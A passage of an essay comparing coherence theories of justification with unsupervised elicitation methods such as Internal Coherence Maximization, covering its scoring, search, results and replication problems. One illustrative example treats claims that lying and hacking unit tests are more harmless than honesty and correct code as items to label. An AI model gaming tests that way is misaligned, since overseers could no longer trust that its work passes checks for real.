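# Coherence theories of justification and the self-training of AI models

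## Coherentism, its two classic objections, and self-training

Coherentism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified by its fit with a whole system of beliefs. Its main opponents, the foundationalists, think that justification has to begin with some beliefs that need no support from others. Critics have long objected that beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false.

The dispute over coherence now bears on how some language models are trained. A language model is a program that predicts and writes text, and some methods train it on answers it has produced itself. A search procedure keeps the answers that fit together best, and people supply few correct answers or none. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) that on some tasks this works about as well as training on correct answers. If the critics are right about coherence,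 it is puzzling that such training works at all.

### The regress of reasons

People who are asked why they believe something usually cite other beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam because of how she did earlier and how well she has prepared. Those beliefs support her conclusion only if she has reasons for them too, and those reasons need reasons of their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* presents the problem as a dilemma. If the chain of reasons stops at a belief that no reason supports, that belief is unjustified, and so is every belief that rests on it. If the chain never stops, no belief in it is ever justified. The same argument applies to almost any belief.

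Skeptics accept the conclusion, and a few philosophers, the infinitists, think an endless chain is less troubling than it looks. Foundationalists stop the chain at basic beliefs. Descartes wanted these to be beyond doubt, but few ordinary beliefs are beyond doubt or follow strictly from beliefs that are. Many later foundationalists require only that basic beliefs have some support that later evidence can override, such as the support that seeing a red ball gives to the belief that a red ball is there. Donald Davidson complained that they had never explained how an experience, which is not itself a belief, could justify one. For a coherentist, he wrote, "nothing can count as a reason for a belief except another belief".

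The chain of reasons could also form a circle, so that A is a reason for B, B for C, and C for A. This does not require infinitely many beliefs. But someone who doubts C, and hears that C rests on B and B on A, gets no further reason to believe C from hearing that A rests on C.

In 1985, Laurence BonJour gave a more radical answer, denying that justification runs in a line from belief to belief. On his holistic view, coherence justifies the system as a whole, and a single belief is justified by its place in that system, so the regress never starts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a belief can belong to a highly coherent system without fitting any of the other beliefs in it. To be justified, a belief must therefore also contribute to the system's coherence.

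A coherence theory of justification is easily confused with a coherence theory of truth, on which a belief's truth consists in its belonging to a coherent system. Some of the British idealists held such a view of truth. Most modern coherentists instead take truth to be correspondence with the facts, or leave the notion unanalysed, and claim only that coherence justifies belief and perhaps indicates truth. The difference matters here because if truth were coherence, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs could not be false, and nobody would need to ask whether it matched the world.

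### Three things called coherence

The word "coherence" covers at least three properties, and arguments about language models slide between them.

Logical consistency is the weakest form of coherence. A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. "Paris is in France", "penguins cannot fly" and "seven is larger than two" are consistent, though they are unrelated.

Probabilistic coherence applies to degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. A standard test is whether someone who bets according to her credences would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes will occur, and someone gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.5. She will pay 1.10 in total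 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that each pay 1 if their outcome occurs. Only one ticket will pay out, so she loses 0.10 either way. Coherent credences can still be wildly wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) notes that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

Coherentists usually understand coherence as mutual support, where each belief makes the others more likely. A. C. Ewing's early definition required each belief in the set to follow logically from the rest taken together, a condition that almost no set of everyday beliefs meets. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample with three claims about a robbery: John was at the scene, John owns a gun of the type the robber used, and John deposited a large sum in the bank the next day. These claims clearly cohere, although none follows from the other two.

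C. I. Lewis, whose 1946 book started the probabilistic study of the subject, loosened the requirement. He called a set of reported facts congruent if each is more probable given all the others than without them. Suppose the probability that John was at the scene is one in a thousand before anyone knows about the gun and the money, and one in twenty afterwards. The gun and the money then support his presence. If his presence and the money also raise the probability that he owns such a gun, and his presence and the gun raise the probability of the deposit, the set is congruent.

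Lewis's definition uses probabilities, which is one source of the confusion. It assumes a probabilistically coherent set of credences and uses it to measure how far some propositions support one another. Given the same credences, the claims about John can strongly support one another while the claims about Paris, penguins and the number seven give one another no support.

BonJour's account combines all three properties. A coherent system must be logically consistent, and it is more coherent the more probabilistically consistent it is and the more numerous and stronger the inferential links between its beliefs. Unexplained anomalies and a split into unconnected parts make it less coherent. BonJour says little about how to weigh these factors when comparing systems. Machine-learning papers use the term in other ways. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025), for example,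 a model is coherent if it gives consistent outputs for inputs that are equivalent for the task. A model could be consistent in this way even if its answers to different questions did not support each other.

### The isolation and alternative-systems objections

Coherence is a relation among beliefs and doesn't involve the world they are about. The isolation objection is that a system of beliefs could therefore be perfectly coherent yet have no contact with reality, so it is unclear why coherence should be a guide to truth.

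The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it. If coherence were enough for justification, both systems would be justified, although they cannot both be true.

Most well-known coherentists have responded by giving special standing to beliefs close to experience. BonJour, for example, required observational input. Depending on what that standing is, the result may be weak foundationalism, the view that some beliefs have a little credibility of their own, which coherence can increase but not create. Lewis held this view openly.

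### Training a model on its own labels

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they give it the opening of a passage, have it predict the next word (strictly, the next token, often a piece of a word), and adjust its internal numbers slightly so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. After enough text, the model predicts very well. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts a high probability on "Louisiana". A model at this stage, called a pretrained model, has learned only to continue text. It has not been trained to answer questions helpfully or truthfully.

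Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the pretrained model to some purpose. It often relies on labels, which are answers attached to examples, such as "true" or "false" for a claim, "correct" or "incorrect" for a solution to a sum, or "A is better" for a pair of replies. Golden labels are the reference answers in a dataset that researchers take as correct. Developers can also use labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs as the labelers would. They then train the first model to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the judgments come from people.

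In self-training, a model learns from labels, answers or rewards that it produces itself. A model can hardly teach itself what it does not know, so advocates of self-training aim to draw out what it learned in pretraining. They think it already grasps concepts such as mathematical correctness and truthfulness, and only has to be trained to apply them on request. Doing this without labels from outside the model is called unsupervised elicitation.

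The main reason to want self-training is that tasks are outgrowing people's ability to label them. People can check a school arithmetic problem, but they are much less reliable on tasks too hard for them to demonstrate or evaluate. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on flawed human input learn to copy mistakes in demonstrations and exploit flaws in feedback. Human labels can hold back a model that outperforms the people who wrote them. But self-training is hard to check on these tasks, because nobody has golden labels to compare the results with.

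A training method without outside labels needs another way to tell good label sets from bad ones, and coherence is the obvious candidate. Internal Coherence Maximization, introduced by Wen and colleagues, looks for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. Other methods may belong to the same family. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats this method, debate between copies of a model, and plain training on a model's own outputs as exact or approximate ways of optimizing coherence.

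| In coherentism | In self-training |
|---|---|
| System of beliefs | Set of labels that the model gives to a dataset |
| Experience | Labels from people, or tests whose results the model does not decide |
| Degree of coherence | Training score |

The parallel is loose in places. A set of labels is far narrower than a person's beliefs, since it usually answers one kind of question about many examples, and the model that assigns the labels also relies on everything it learned in pretraining. The score also has to be a single number, so the algorithm's designer must decide before the search begins how much consistency counts relative to explanatory links, a question BonJour could leave open. And because the score applies to the set as a whole, BonJour's gap reappears, and a wrong label can go unnoticed among thousands of others that fit together well.

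The counterpart of experience is any external anchor, meaning any training input that does not come from the model's own judgments during self-training. A human label is an anchor even when it is mistaken, just as a misleading glimpse is still an experience.

### Whether language models have beliefs that ought to cohere

The parallel would be much weaker if language models had nothing resembling beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that this is true of pretrained models, the kind that does the labeling in Internal Coherence Maximization.

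They grant, for the sake of argument, that such a model represents the world, but not every representation is a belief. If I falsely believe that I am a head chef, my belief is defective, but merely imagining that I am one is not, because truth is the standard for beliefs and not for imaginings. The standard for a pretrained model's internal states is how much they help predict text, so a false but simple picture of the world that improved the predictions would not be defective. These states are therefore not beliefs, and the model is arational, meaning that, like a toaster, it is neither rational nor irrational.

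The same argument applies to coherence. On this account, people should have consistent beliefs because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions. A pretrained model learns from internet text, which is full of contradictions, so requiring the model to be consistent would mean making it learn that text badly.

Hofweber and colleagues think fine-tuning can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states can acquire truth as part of their function, and coherence norms then apply to the model as they do to us. For credences, they borrow an argument from James Joyce. We can score a set of credences by adding up the squared distances from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. Someone who gives 0.6 both to a claim and to its denial scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever is true. Giving 0.5 to each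 scores 0.50 either way. Joyce proved more generally that for any set of credences that violates the laws of probability, some set that obeys them scores better whichever propositions are true. Anyone who aims at truth therefore has a reason to be probabilistically coherent.

This assumes that a model has credences, but a probability for the next word is not a degree of belief in a proposition. Hofweber and colleagues propose deriving credences by asking the model "Is it the case that p?", adding up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and dividing by the total for all the ways of saying yes or no. If yes-answers get 0.6, no-answers 0.2 and evasions the remaining 0.2, the model's credence in p is 0.75. The method captures only what the model's answers reveal, and fails for a model that can lie. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*,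 consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence so far inconclusive.

Herrmann and Levinstein come at the matter from the other side. Against skeptics who say that a language model merely predicts sequences, they object that this infers how a system works from what its training rewarded. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, and we track the truth in some domains all the same, because doing so helped. Predicting text may likewise reward a model for keeping track of which sentences are true. Whether any model does so is then a question for experiment, and they propose four tests for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

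- Accuracy: it is mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is roughly consistent across rewordings, negations and logical combinations.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

They want all four because a representation of something other than truth could meet any one of them alone. A representation of "most Westerners believe this" could satisfy coherence just as well as a representation of truth could. Accuracy alone is no more reliable. In earlier work, they re-examined some probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, that had seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. On a dataset of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the sentences included negations.

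Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) have since applied the four tests in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. In large models, accuracy was strong, and shifting the activations along the directions the probes had found reliably changed what the models did. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that held up across domains, but coherence was only moderate.

Experiments on what models say and decide have found something similar. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in a party game is secretly the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The paper used some of the answers to infer one number per case, the supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict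 the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions often shifted when the same choice was worded as a bet. In another test of two models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for a given case depended on which reasoning the model happened to write first, so it is not obvious whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single run of it.

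Strict probabilistic coherence is harder to find. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chances of various next-day stock movements, each question in a separate session, and calculated how much a bettor could be certain to win against the answers. The guaranteed win ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model to 20% for the least. Coherence also depends heavily on whether the questions share a chat. Filbry and colleagues tested three models, none of them a current frontier system, and found that judgments collected in separate chats broke the laws of probability more than half the time for nearly every combination of model and law. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for one model and to one scenario in thirty for another. A labeling method that shows the model its other labels while it judges each new one therefore operates in the setting where coherence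 is easier to achieve. But a model that can read its earlier numbers can also match them, so coherence within one chat is weak evidence that the model has a settled opinion.

The departures may be shallow. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probabilities read from the models' internal states were seldom exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments generally made them so. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models revised their credences more closely in line with probability theory. This counts somewhat against the expectation that models trained on contradictory text will simply mirror the contradictions. The models are less steady under argument, however. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla's *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) found that most could not maintain a stable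 worldview in conversation, and that even the steadier recent ones eventually gave up key commitments.

None of these results settles the dispute with Hofweber and colleagues, because on Hofweber and colleagues' view a pretrained model could pass all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests and still have no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues ask what standard applies to a state. Herrmann and Levinstein's question of what the state does seems more useful for self-training, because a representation of truth that guides a model's answers can produce good labels whatever standard applies to it.

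The two classic objections don't depend on the outcome either. Lewis defined congruence for reports, and labels are reports in this sense. One can ask whether agreeing reports are likely to be true without knowing whether the witnesses believe them. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, it makes no sense to say that a pretrained model ought to make its labels cohere, or that it is justified in holding them. But anyone who plans to train on those labels still needs some reason to think they are true, and when there are no other labels to compare them with, the available reason is their coherence.

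## How Internal Coherence Maximization labels its own training data

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels that scores highly for coherence. It starts from an unlabeled dataset in which each example is a claim that is either true or false, and it gives every example one of those two labels. In one dataset that Wen and colleagues used, an example consists of a school arithmetic problem, a proposed solution, and the words "I think this Claim is", which the pretrained model completes with "True" or "False".

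### The score

The score of a labeled dataset D is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

Here P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels, I(D) is the number of contradictions among them, and α, which the researchers choose, sets the relative weight of the two.

To calculate mutual predictability, the algorithm takes one example and puts all the others into the prompt along with their labels. It then reads off the probability that the model gives to the label the remaining example currently has. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

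P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples)

where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithms of smaller probabilities are negative, so the best possible value is zero.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. If the prompt labels the claim favoring honesty "True" and the claim favoring lying "False", the model can infer that the labels follow the ordinary notion of harmlessness and will then predict "True" for the claim favoring correct code.

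Labeling everything "True" also makes the labels easy to predict. When every claim in the prompt is labeled "True", the model is likely to predict "True" for the next claim, regardless of its content. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 under the sensible labeling of the four claims and 0.99 when all four are labeled "True". The uniform labeling then has a higher mutual predictability (−0.04) than the sensible one (−0.42).

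The second term of the score penalizes such solutions. People write a rule stating which labels contradict each other. For instance, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, nor can two different answers to the same question. In the example, labeling all four claims "True" breaks the rule for both pairs. The published formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so I(D) is 4.

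The penalty is small, however. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes reduce it to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels. At 50, the uniform labeling in the example still scores higher than the sensible one (−6.0 against −21.1). The probabilities in this example are made up, but Wen and colleagues did find that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions in the labels. The algorithm therefore also repairs contradictions directly, and this repair probably matters more than the penalty. Whether it prevents uniform labeling depends on the consistency rule, since a rule that two different answers cannot both be true still permits labeling every answer "False".

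### Mutual predictability and congruence

Mutual predictability closely resembles Lewis's congruence. Both depend on how each member of a set fits with all the others, but ICM measures the degree of fit, whereas Lewis classified a set only as congruent or not.

The score, though, omits half of Lewis's comparison, namely how probable each label is without the others. A good model will give "True" a high probability for "Paris is in France", "penguins cannot fly" and "seven is larger than two", with or without the other two in the prompt. These claims would score close to the maximum, although they do not support one another. Measuring support would require subtracting the log probability that each label has on its own.

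The labels also support one another in an unusual way. Those in the prompt help mainly by showing the model what it is supposed to judge. Wen and colleagues describe the score in much this way, as high when the labels together specify a single concept. In the robbery example, by contrast, the gun and the bank deposit bear on whether John was at the scene. Whether a solution to a problem about pencils is correct has no bearing on whether a solution to a problem about apples is correct.

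This kind of scoring takes a lot of compute because it conditions every label on all the others. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, this compute requirement limits ICM to tasks with few possible answers.

### The search

With 2,560 examples, there are 2^2,560 possible labelings, far too many to score. ICM searches for a good one with a method inspired by simulated annealing. This technique sometimes accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck early, and does so less often as the search goes on.

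1. The algorithm picks eight examples at random, gives them random labels, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It samples an example. This can be one that already has a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. Unlabeled examples that the consistency rule connects to labeled ones are much more likely to come up, for instance by a factor of 100.
3. It gives the example whichever label the model finds more probable in view of all the other labels.
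4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries every consistent combination of labels for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It compares the score with what it was before step 2. If the score has risen, the change stays. If it has fallen by some amount d, the change stays with probability exp(−d/T), where T is the temperature, which falls as the search proceeds. The algorithm then returns to step 2.

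Starting with eight random labels is a compromise between starting with none and starting with the whole dataset labeled. With none, the model has no examples of the task, and its first labels are hardly better than chance. When Wen and colleagues started with random labels for the whole dataset, or with the model's unaided guesses, the search often got stuck in a bad solution.

The algorithm has to repair inconsistencies before it decides whether to accept a new label. Suppose it has labeled several answers to a question wrongly but consistently, and then assigns a correct label that contradicts them. If it decided before making repairs, it would probably reject the correct label. Repairing first allows it to change the old labels to agree with the new one.

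Adding a label usually adds a negative number to the score, so the score rises only if the new label makes the others easier to predict. With α at 50, a label that the model gives a probability of 0.8 lowers the score by about 11 if it doesn't change the probabilities of the other labels. The algorithm keeps such a label about one time in three at the starting temperature of 10. By the hundredth step, the temperature has fallen to about 1.8, and the algorithm keeps such a label about one time in 500. In a test on 128 examples, the search took between 2.0 and 3.9 steps per label on average, depending on the dataset.

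Researchers can then fine-tune the model on the labeled examples or put as many of them as will fit into a prompt.

### The main results

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pretrained Llama 3.1 models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for arithmetic and the 70-billion-parameter version for everything else. The three main datasets each supplied between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples. GSM8K contains the school arithmetic problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, with several answers to each. Alpaca contains pairs of replies to a user's request, and the task is to decide which is more helpful and harmless. A fourth task was to decide which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's.

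The table gives the percentage of test examples the models got right after learning from each kind of label. The last column is for labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model that OpenAI had already trained extensively with human feedback.

| Task | ICM labels | Golden labels | Human labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 |
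| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 |

Before Internal Coherence Maximization was applied, the pretrained models scored 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca when prompted without examples (zero-shot). Contrast-consistent search, an earlier unsupervised method that trains a probe using logical consistency alone, scored 67%, 63% and 53% on the same benchmarks.

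The Alpaca result is limited evidence that ICM improves on human judgment. Each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority view of four. ICM therefore did better than noisy human labels at predicting less noisy human labels.

The blog task is closest to the method's intended use, because people do it badly. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on a sample of the test set and 53.8% of the time on the training examples they labeled. Their answers could still be checked against golden labels, because the bloggers had stated their own gender. A model prompted with the annotators' labels did much worse than one prompted with labels it had generated itself.

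Wen and colleagues write that the results at first seemed too good to be true. They reran the experiments on different datasets and on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One co-author replicated the findings with separate code on the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, where many of the team work.

In further experiments, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped moderately when all eight starting labels were wrong. Removing the consistency rule also caused a moderate drop on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, the search without the rule almost always gave every example the same label.

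Wen and colleagues also made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had its errors scattered at random. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better, and the difference must come from how the errors were distributed. ICM's errors presumably follow from the model's own idea of what is correct, so they don't obscure that idea the way random errors do. This is a reason to think coherent labels are easier to learn from, but it isn't evidence that coherence made any of them true.

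### An assistant trained without human labels

In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a much stronger Anthropic model. Standard ICM has to fit all its labeled examples into one prompt, which is impractical when a single example takes thousands of tokens, so they used a variant. The pretrained model first labels all the data, and the algorithm splits the data into parts. For each part, the algorithm fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels of all the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. When labels contradict each other, the algorithm keeps the most confident one and changes the others to match. The cycle then repeats.

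This variant still uses the other labels to predict each label. But it has no temperature and never calculates the score to decide whether to keep a change, so we can learn little from its success about the value of the original search.

Wen and colleagues used Internal Coherence Maximization to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant. For comparison, they trained a second assistant in the same way from human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in its products. A reward model from the development of Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants. They scored the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

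On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average. Its lead was clear on two difficult parts of the test, where it was right 66% of the time and most of the others were close to guessing. Wen, Ankner and colleagues' *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a June 2025 summary of the first version of the work, had reported that a smaller reward model and an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku both beat their human-supervised counterparts. ICM's average rose from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, but the Sonnet model gained even more from good human labels. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, moving to the larger Llama model had closed the gap with golden labels. It is therefore hard to predict from these results whether a still more capable model would need human labels less.

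### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM ought to fail. They imagined someone who prefers poems about the sun and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The golden labels always marked that poem as the better one, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

The labels the sun-lover wanted are perfectly coherent because they all follow one simple rule, and a model that saw enough of them could probably predict the rest. But nothing leads the search to that rule when the model already judges poems by other standards. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only elicit concepts that are salient to the pretrained model. A concept is more salient the more readily the model picks it up from the data without being told which feature matters.

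Naming the right concept in a prompt may not be enough to get labels for it if another concept is more salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked for political statements to be labelled by factual correctness, but nearly all the methods they tried gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

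### How much of the gain needs coherence

The method that uses less compute comes from *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), a re-examination of ICM by largely the same group. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested some of ICM's components separately on the same datasets.

ICM's simplest ingredient is the few randomly labeled examples it starts from. Putting such examples in the prompt closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between the model's zero-shot accuracy and its accuracy with many golden examples. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought accuracy within a percentage point of that with golden examples. Even badly labeled examples apparently show the model what kind of question it faces and in what form to answer. This may also partly explain why ICM still worked when it started with eight wrong labels. Correct labels mattered more on GSM8K,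 where accuracy reached about 68% with golden labels but only about 61% with random ones.

The next component is bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples in the prompt for the next. Shrivastava and colleagues combined this with a consistency rule: after each round, the answer with the most confident "True" took precedence over any that contradicted it. The combination closed 83 to 100% of the gap for prompting. When they used it to fine-tune the model, it closed 91 to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels.

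None of these methods calculates mutual predictability, but as Shrivastava and colleagues point out, bootstrapping tends to raise it anyway because each new label is chosen in light of existing ones. The result with random labels is stronger evidence against an explanation based on coherence. Random labels do not support one another, so any gain from them must have another cause, and on Alpaca they produced nearly all of the gain. Coherence among the labels may still explain the remaining gain on tasks like GSM8K. In the online discussion of Wen and colleagues' original post, a researcher who mentored the follow-up work reported becoming "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who had been replicating the project, thought that the consistency rule and the words in the prompt that name the concept, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness", mattered more.

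GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times as many training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly 10 percentage points, but the simple unsupervised methods gained less, and usually nothing. Some runs collapsed to between 50 and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once, rather than repeatedly during training, prevented the collapse, but the larger dataset still brought no improvement. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach a model new things, while these methods only draw out what it already knows. They did not test ICM on the larger dataset, so it may or may not have the same problem.

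One reason they didn't is that ICM is slow. Each step needs a separate calculation for every label already in the set, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

They also could not reproduce the original results. When they ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Accuracy on the blog posts peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Stopping the search at the peak would not be a fair fix because finding the peak requires correct labels. Other researchers told them they had run into similar problems.

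The original prompts also ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number rather than a word. Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random examples somewhat more. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 78% accuracy with golden examples and about 75% zero-shot, compared with about 65% zero-shot in the original. They are not sure that the prompt explains the whole difference in zero-shot accuracy. But if their figures are right, the model was already far more accurate than the human annotators without ICM, and ICM could add only about three points.

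The more serious problem is with TruthfulQA, where Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule as a ban on two different answers both being true. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the code instead requires two answers to a question to receive the same label if their golden labels match, and different labels if they don't. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg have the same golden label as answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that does not host the national government. If the model labels one of them false with high confidence, the rule forces it to label the others false too, even if it could not have judged them individually.

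The consistency rule reveals which answers belong together, though not which group is the true one. This grouping comes from the answer key, so it brings outside information into an experiment that was supposed to have no outside labels. Deleting the labels from the data file, as Wen and colleagues did in their check, would not remove that information if the file kept the group identifiers. The leak probably does not explain the whole result, since accuracy fell only moderately when they dropped the rule. Still, the 90.9% on TruthfulQA is not a clean measure of what a model can do with its own judgments alone, and GSM8K and Alpaca are better evidence.

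### Later uses

Some later work has successfully applied ICM to other tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to about 2,000 crowdsourced judgments of everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. With each of four open models, at least 81% of ICM's labels agreed with the human ones. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four.

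Alizadeh and colleagues got more uneven results on a second benchmark. With the smaller Llama model, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense moral judgments, but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant. They did not compare ICM with random examples or bootstrapping, so it is unclear how much the search itself contributed.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups. Feng also co-wrote the original ICM paper. For a country or political party, the pretrained model labeled survey answers by whether the group would give them. A chat model then used these labeled answers, included in its prompt, to predict the group's answers to new questions. With the larger Llama model, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy on an international survey and 81.9% on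 an American one, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% using the groups' actual majority answers. The two kinds of labels also gave similar results when the task was to predict which reply a certain kind of user would prefer or to write answers that represent a political group.

Mahbub and colleagues repeated the comparison with equally accurate but less coherent labels, and the coherent labels did about eight points better on both surveys. On the international survey, the incoherent labels did no better than no examples at all. The effect that Wen and colleagues found therefore extends beyond their own datasets, although Mahbub and colleagues did not test bootstrapping either.

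ICM was less reliable with weaker models and with groups that the model may know little about. With OLMo-3-7B, the smallest of the six models, ICM's labels made predictions worse on three of the four datasets. Even the larger Llama model did badly on Nigeria. Mahbub and colleagues then looked up the true answers to four questions whose ICM labels had fitted worst with the rest, held those answers fixed, and ran the search again. Accuracy on new questions about Nigeria rose by about 33 points, to 70%. With true answers to four randomly chosen questions instead, accuracy reached only 42%. Adding the true answers to the worst-fitting questions lowered the coherence score, even though the labels became more accurate.

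## Why many incompatible labelings are equally coherent

The more coherent labels for Nigeria were the less accurate ones, which is less surprising given the alternative-systems objection. If false systems can be as coherent as the true one, a search for coherence need not end at the truth.

### Bishop Stubbs and the fairy tale

Early critics raised the objection against the coherence theory of truth. Bertrand Russell raised it against Harold Joachim, a British idealist who held that truth is the coherence of one complete system. In a 1907 essay, reprinted in *Philosophical Essays*, Russell considers the false claim that Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder. Joachim can call the claim false because it doesn't fit the system, but it fails to fit only because we already take other claims about Stubbs to be true. If we add a victim, a trial and an executioner, we get a system in which the hanging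 fits and the bishop's actual death does not. Russell saw no evidence that a system of false propositions could not be just as coherent as the true one, "as in a good novel". In a smaller example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, "I am a coffee cup" coheres with "I am not a human", "I am in the kitchen cupboard" and "I weigh 7 ounces".

Joachim had argued that only one system could be a complete experience. Russell replied that "experience" is ambiguous. Anyone can picture the bishop on the gallows, and that is an experience of a kind. If Joachim meant only experiences in which we grasp something true, he was relying on the notion of truth that his theory was supposed to explain.

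Schlick argued in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934) that a coherence theorist must consider a consistent fairy tale as true as a chemistry textbook. The storyteller could avoid conflict with astronomy by setting the tale on a distant star, or could demand that astronomers change their statements to agree with the tale. Schlick also noted that we can make a contradictory set of statements consistent in several ways, depending on which ones we give up.

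ICM uses the score to make this choice whenever it repairs a contradiction. Schlick considered a similar rule, which keeps the statements that require the fewest changes elsewhere. He rejected it because we must first decide which statements to apply it to. Nobody would include jokes and deliberate lies, but to exclude them we have to know where the statements came from. Schlick thought we trust a statement because of its origin, not because it agrees with other statements. In his view, coherence had looked like a good test of truth only because its defenders were thinking of scientific statements, which already came from observation.

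According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, coherentists usually reply that a true proposition has to cohere with a system that people believe, and nobody believes the one in which the bishop hangs. Ralph Walker objected that, on a coherence theory, the claim "people believe this system" must itself be true by coherence, and a novelist can write that claim into the novel too. Defenders answer that people do believe some systems and not others, and that a coherentist can accept this fact like anyone else.

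### BonJour's reply

The objection to a coherence theory of justification is that two incompatible systems could both be justified. BonJour's 1985 reply began with the systems people actually hold. He argued that an invented system doesn't compete with ours until someone believes it, and that it must then stay coherent over the long run as new beliefs come in.

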